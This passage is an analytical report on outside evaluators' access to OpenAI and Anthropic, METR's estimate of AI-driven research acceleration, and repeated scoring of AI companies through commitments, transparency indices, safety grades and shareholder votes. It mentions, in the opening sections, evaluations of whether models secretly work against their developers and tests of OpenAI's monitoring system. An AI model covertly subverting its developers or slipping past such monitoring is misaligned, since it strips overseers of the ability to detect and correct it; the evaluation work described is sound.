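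OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November and gave each a specific subject. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe them:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
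- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds details about contact with staff. Apollo's terms are the best documented of the four, so the table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

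| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices generally; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Four claims about whether models subvert safeguards and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| People and duration | Six people; press reports give no end date | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Freely with staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else who approaches it |
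| Redaction | Narrow categories only; METR can dispute a redaction publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's findings | Two reports, covering methods, conclusions and questions Apollo couldn't assess |
| Payment | None, though METR accepts free use of models | Press reports don't say |

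Anthropic's terms are broader, and METR can choose what to look into. But Anthropic keeps its architecture off limits, and a change in architecture may determine whether people can still read a model's reasoning. OpenAI says it may show its assessors source code when their subject requires it. An evaluator with a narrow question and the right files may learn more about that question than one with a broader remit.

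### The dispute over Altman's pledge

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

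The critics are right about the pledge as it stood in November. Unlike a new employee, an assessor can't ask someone at OpenAI a question over lunch without telling the company first. This matters more since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, partly over their contact with outsiders. An employee worried about her job is unlikely to approach Apollo if Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can talk properly.

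Apollo also can't publish what it learns from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that his team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo could look for the test records or, if it had no access to them, ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how that limited its conclusions, but not the story itself. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. It also lets OpenAI keep a true and important claim out of a report, though its refusal would raise some suspicion.

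OpenAI may still honour Altman's pledge, since it calls these agreements a first phase. But it presented them as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention the pledge. The accord calls for independent assessment, which is much less than an employee's access. OpenAI also had reason to avoid appearing secretive that week, because California had just sued it over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents. Since a rival's example, a promise to the president and the lawsuit all gave OpenAI reasons to make the agreements, nobody can say how much the researchers who had asked for embedded evaluators influenced the decision.

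### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

The most revealing inspection so far began before either set of terms existed. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and published its findings on 5 November. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this work was separate from that of the embedded evaluators.

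METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true one were 1.3 or 3 times. Its clearest evidence was Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speed-up.

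Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from using AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI. METR saw no obstacle that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and had little confidence in its current view.

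The inspection let METR make an estimate that outsiders could not have worked out. It was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published because it included models the company had not released. METR also treated the staff's own claims with suspicion, as it had in May. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered casually and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

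METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, using about 15 interviews and internal data, including data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted material, which they did. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

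McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. The racing model supports this argument, since the danger in that model is lowest when teams know least about one another's capabilities. But the argument only justifies withholding the details from the public. Anthropic could show the full report to a government body or a second evaluator without helping its rivals, and either could then say whether METR had interpreted the evidence fairly. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena the full report.

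METR's judgement deserves some weight for two reasons. Mowshowitz says its team had not expected much acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so they were not just confirming what they already believed. They also reported their disagreements. But the finding may have been welcome to Anthropic. It alarmed people who worry about AI, but investors who were about to buy the company's shares may have been pleased to hear that its research had doubled in speed. Anthropic's willingness to let this conclusion appear is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat one that was bad for sales.

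### Whom the evaluators depend on

A company that wanted to look careful could invite a respected evaluator, show it harmless material and advertise the visit. The company chooses who comes in, and can choose someone else next time. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audited often reported false readings. METR avoids half of this problem by refusing payment from the companies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that METR is funded by donations, but that companies give it access to models and free use of them.

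METR estimates that it spent about 400,000 dollars of free OpenAI credits on the Hugging Face investigation, which took six days at OpenAI plus the related analysis. That is 8 per cent of the roughly 5 million dollars that METR told donors each of its three main lines of work could use in 2026 (METR, 2025). Access matters even more than the credits, because METR can't do this work without it and can't get it anywhere else. In a footnote to its Hugging Face report, METR says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone after the next incident, and that this influenced its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions.

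Goodfire is closer to its client than METR is. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that might later sell itself to a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic's stated standard is stricter. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says that Anthropic's evaluators must be independent, so they cannot hold its shares or take its funding.

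Even a fully independent team may be too small. Anthropic compares its team to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs responds in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams with decades of practice behind them, while six people at Anthropic will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. They will find real problems where they look, but nobody should assume that the rest of the company is sound.

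Partial access is still useful. If METR had refused to work under Anthropic's veto, nobody outside would have learned that the company had miscounted its survey. If it had insisted on the right to publish everything about the acceleration, Anthropic would probably have refused, and people would have had only the company's own figures. Partial access does more harm than good when readers mistake it for a full audit. Evaluators can guard against this by saying what they asked for, what they got and what the company removed, and by refusing terms that stop them from saying so. By that standard, the silent exits of the spring and the undisclosed redactions of the monitoring trial were bad arrangements, and METR's terms at Anthropic are much better.

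Someone other than management could also choose the evaluator. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already has the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not used that power for the August 2026 report. An evaluator picked by the trustees would have less reason to worry about annoying Anthropic's executives.

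### What the inspections changed

Finding a problem does not by itself change anything, and the changes evaluators have obtained differ greatly in value. The correction to Anthropic's survey is easy to attribute to METR, because outsiders could not see how each employee had answered and Anthropic had already published its version before METR objected. But the correction would affect only a document. Opus 4.6 had been on the market since February, before METR's official review began, so the review could not have influenced its release.

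The fixes to OpenAI's monitoring system matter more, since they affect a safeguard in daily use. If they have lasted, they are the clearest case of evaluators steering a frontier company, though on a small scale. But OpenAI was already expanding the system and might have found the same flaws itself. A second visit by the same researchers would show whether the fixes work, and METR's planned return to the subject may include one.

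There is no public evidence that an evaluator's finding has stopped a training run or delayed a launch. OpenAI paused some of its training in July, before METR and Redwood had reported anything about the attack, and resumed its largest run on 28 August, two days after they published. OpenAI had seen their drafts by then and may have used them to prepare better safeguards, but neither OpenAI nor the evaluators have said so. None of the published terms gives an evaluator the right to delay a model.

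The acceleration report could have a larger effect. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands relative to that policy. If Anthropic agrees with Cotra, it will have to show what it is doing differently as a result. If it disagrees, outsiders will have trouble judging who is right, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

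## Repeated measurement: promises, disclosure scores and shareholder votes

An evaluator who spends a few weeks inside a company learns what it was doing in those weeks. Finding out whether a practice lasts requires asking the same questions again later. Several groups now score AI companies repeatedly, and shareholders vote on some similar questions at annual meetings. If a company publishes its safety tests one year and not the next, its scores should fall. A practice that continues through several rounds has probably become routine.

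Scores alone can't show why a company changed. The climate-letter experiment had hundreds of control companies, but an AI index is meant to score every important developer, which leaves few or none for comparison. Laws, lawsuits and accidents also affect them all between editions.

A company can also raise its score without changing its conduct, because most scores depend on what it publishes. Suppose an index covers ten precautions, and a company takes six of them but has told the public about only three. If it puts up a web page about the other three, its score doubles from 30 to 60 per cent. Outsiders haven't steered the company, but they can now complain if it drops any of the six precautions.

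### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary promises to President Biden's administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for evidence that the 16 had kept their promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed 76 per cent of the time and resolved their disagreements by talking with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if documents it had itself published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

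The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. The average for that promise was either 17 or 23 per cent, because the study gives the software company Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. They did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested their models for all the dangers the promises listed, and no company earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI.

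A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight promises was about reporting to the public, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Some of the high scores are also too generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but Wang and colleagues gave the points to the eight companies that made no models producing either. The other eight averaged 84 per cent.

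The study can't show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent. Both groups had at least 15 months to comply, and Wang and colleagues think the early signatories more likely scored higher because their practices already fitted the promises better, rather than because they had done more to comply. Someone could test this by applying the same 30 questions to documents from 2022 and early 2023.

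### The Seoul deadline

In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish a safety policy by February 2025, and this promise is easier to check because it had a deadline. On a strict count, at least four companies missed it. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI still had no policy in December 2025, and IBM's and Samsung's documents fell short of one. METR counted 12 policies that December, so at most 12 companies met the deadline. The true number may be lower because METR's count includes policies published late.

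### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest series of scores comes from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) set out to encourage developers to share more information and to track whether they did. Its 100 yes-or-no questions cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it. The first edition, in October 2023, scored ten developers using publicly available information the researchers could find. The average was 37 out of 100, and the highest score was 54.

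Seven months later the average score had risen to 58. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) used the same questions in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, but they asked the companies to submit answers instead of searching for them. Fourteen developers did so, and the average developer disclosed new information on about 17 questions. These disclosures raised the average score by about 14 points, which accounts for much of the rise.

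The companies gave the new information in reports that the researchers had requested, or in documents they updated while answering, which is good evidence that the index caused the disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, published its first model card (a document describing a model and how its maker tested it) for its Jurassic-2 model, and disclosed the carbon emissions from training it. OpenAI, however, gained only one point. Some of the overall rise also came from a change in which companies took part. The average score on data labour went from 17 to 50 per cent largely because more of the developers said they didn't use outside workers for it.

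The average fell to 41 in 2025, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had changed so much that the fall is hard to interpret. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, while 55 were new and the rest were revised. Some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in very general terms, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Only seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers wrote the other six. The companies' own reports scored about twice as high, partly because they contained facts that nobody outside could have found. The 2025 edition also added xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which all scored below the average.

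Comparing the same companies over time removes one of these problems. Six appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The six fell by 11 points in 2025, compared with 17 for the whole index. (Elsewhere the 2025 edition gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, which would make the fall 12 points.) Some of the fall must be due to harder questions, but companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed a year earlier. OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power. Meta said what type of chip it had used but not how many. AI21 Labs withheld its emissions and the size of its training data, both of which it had revealed in 2024. So the index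 probably caused some disclosures that lasted only a year.

IBM's score, by contrast, rose from 64 to 95. Almost all its answers followed the format of the examples the researchers had sent out. IBM sells AI to other businesses, as do Writer and AI21 Labs, which came second and third. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know more about a model's data and risks because they take on some of those risks themselves. The largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took five consecutive places in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If they are right, an index can shame a leading company into average behaviour, but getting it to do better would take other pressure.

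Bommasani and colleagues accept that it is notoriously difficult to attribute changes in corporate behaviour, and describe an earlier audit that came closer to having a control group. Researchers had found that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much better for some groups than for others. A year later, a second audit found that all three companies had greatly reduced the gaps. It also tested Amazon and Kairos for the first time, and found gaps about as large as the first three companies had started with. Evidently the whole industry had not improved on its own, which makes it more likely that the first audit had an effect. An AI index could copy this by leaving some companies out of one edition and adding them to the next, though it would have to choose them at random to be sure of its effect.

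A new European law will make it harder to tell whether the index is responsible for changes in the next scores. Developers that sell in the European Union now have to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues matched some of the index's questions to the official template. They expect scores on training data to rise from 2026, but a company would gain those points by complying with the law, even if the index had no influence on it.

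### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Yes-or-no scores also miss delays, which can matter as much as whether a company publishes at all. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. On 3 April a Google executive said the release was "experimental" and a card would follow when the product launched properly, according to TIME. By then Google had offered the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users. On 9 April Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) noted that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all major new models more powerful than the best then available.

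Twenty-two days after the release, Google published a short card with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, it replaced the card with a 17-page version that described specific tests. A longer report seems to have followed in late June, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

On 29 August the activist group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of breaking the promise it made in Seoul to report publicly on its models' risks. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name everyone who tested each model and say when.

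Google answered that it was keeping its promises. It also told TIME that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the British government's AI Security Institute only after releasing it, and named three outside testers, including Apollo Research. It had not replied earlier when a journalist asked whether it had shared the model with governments. In its statement to the press, Google didn't promise a timetable or accept the parliamentarians' definition of deployment.

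The safety reports all came out before the parliamentarians' letter, so the letter can't have caused them. The parliamentarians can probably take credit for the naming of the testers, which meets part of their third demand for this one model. Journalists may have had more effect in April. The first card appeared a week after Fortune's story, while Google was still calling the model a preview. That seems to be earlier than the executive had planned, but Google could have been preparing the card anyway.

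Other companies were late too. OpenAI took the same 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July, when the letter came out. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group chose Google because DeepMind is based in London. Recording the days between each model's release and its first full safety report would show whether Google got faster after the campaign, and whether it improved more than companies PauseAI had not targeted. An index that records only whether a report exists would give Google the point however late the report was.

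### Grades for safety

Other scorecards judge the quality of a company's precautions as well as what it discloses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives companies letter grades from A+ to F. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on public information and a survey that five of the companies completed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

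Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Existential safety, which concerns dangers to humanity as a whole, was the weakest category. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got an F. The reviewers gave the companies some credit for monitoring models' reasoning and for planning against a loss of control. Anthropic's grade for sharing information was much higher, a B+, so a company can be fairly open about its work without convincing experts that it is ready for the worst dangers.

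Eight of the nine companies also had grades from the previous edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced in December 2025. Since then, Meta's grade had risen slightly, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen, and the other three had stayed the same. This is some evidence that the industry wasn't improving, although half a year is a short time, and small changes in the reviewers' opinions could move a company from C+ to C.

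The institute also has its own views, and organised the 2023 letter asking companies to pause. Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, led Anthropic's first funding round, though using outside reviewers makes it less likely that this affected Anthropic's grade. Publishing each reviewer's marks separately would show whether one generous or severe reviewer had decided the companies' ranking.

A scorecard also has to continue for years to be useful, which is difficult when it depends on one person. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI Lab Watch* published a new scorecard of companies' safety practices in May 2025. The following month he argued that companies' reports on their own tests mostly don't support the companies' conclusions. His work covered something the larger index left out, because a transparency index can give a company a point for publishing such a report even if its reasoning is poor. As of September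 2025, Stein-Perlman had stopped maintaining the site, and noted that he might return to it or hand it to someone else. Unless somebody takes it over and scores companies in the same way, nobody will be able to use it to compare companies' conduct before and after the incidents of 2026.

### Shareholder votes

Shareholders can use a vote both to put pressure on a company and to measure dissatisfaction among investors. Investors in Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have proposed that the companies report on the dangers of generative AI, such as misinformation. Such proposals are usually advisory, so a company could ignore one even if it passed. But the vote shows how many investors are dissatisfied, and repeating the proposal the next year shows whether their number is growing.

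The same shareholder vote result means different things at different companies because their shares carry different voting rights. Each Microsoft share carries one vote. Alphabet has three classes of shares, which carry ten votes, one vote and no votes, and its founders hold most of the ten-vote shares. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls the company through shares that carry extra votes.

When the founders cast all their votes against a proposal, its support among the other shareholders is its overall support divided by the share of votes that the founders don't hold. Suppose the founders hold 52 per cent of the votes and a proposal gets 18 per cent overall. The other shareholders hold 48 per cent, so the proposal won 37.5 per cent of their votes (18 divided by 48) despite its heavy defeat overall. It would have needed only 24 per cent overall to win half of their votes. If the founders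 held 60 per cent, 18 per cent overall would mean 45 per cent of the rest.

This assumes that everyone votes. If the founders cast all their votes but the other shareholders cast only four-fifths of theirs, the founders' 52 per cent becomes 57.5 per cent of the votes cast. Overall support of 18 per cent would then mean about 42 per cent support among the others who voted. Anyone reporting a vote should therefore state whether the percentages are based on all the votes shareholders hold or only those they cast.

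At Anthropic, the co-founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, so the same 18 per cent overall would be 36 per cent of the remaining votes. The co-founders also hold some of those remaining votes, so if they opposed the proposal, support among outside investors would be above 36 per cent.

Changes in the founders' holdings can look like changes of opinion. If the founders in the first example sold shares until they had 48 per cent of the votes, and the proposal still won 37.5 per cent of the remaining votes, its overall support would rise from 18 to 19.5 per cent. An activist might announce that she was winning investors over when nobody had changed their mind. The proposal's wording also affects its support, since a request for a report will attract investors who would never vote to delay a model.

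Votes also leave out some of the campaigners' successes and make it seem that shareholders almost never get what they want. Investors often withdraw a proposal when the company agrees to part of it, so the proposals that reach a vote are mostly the ones that managers refused. A fairer record would list every proposal that investors filed, what the company offered in return for withdrawal, and whether the company was still doing it two years later.
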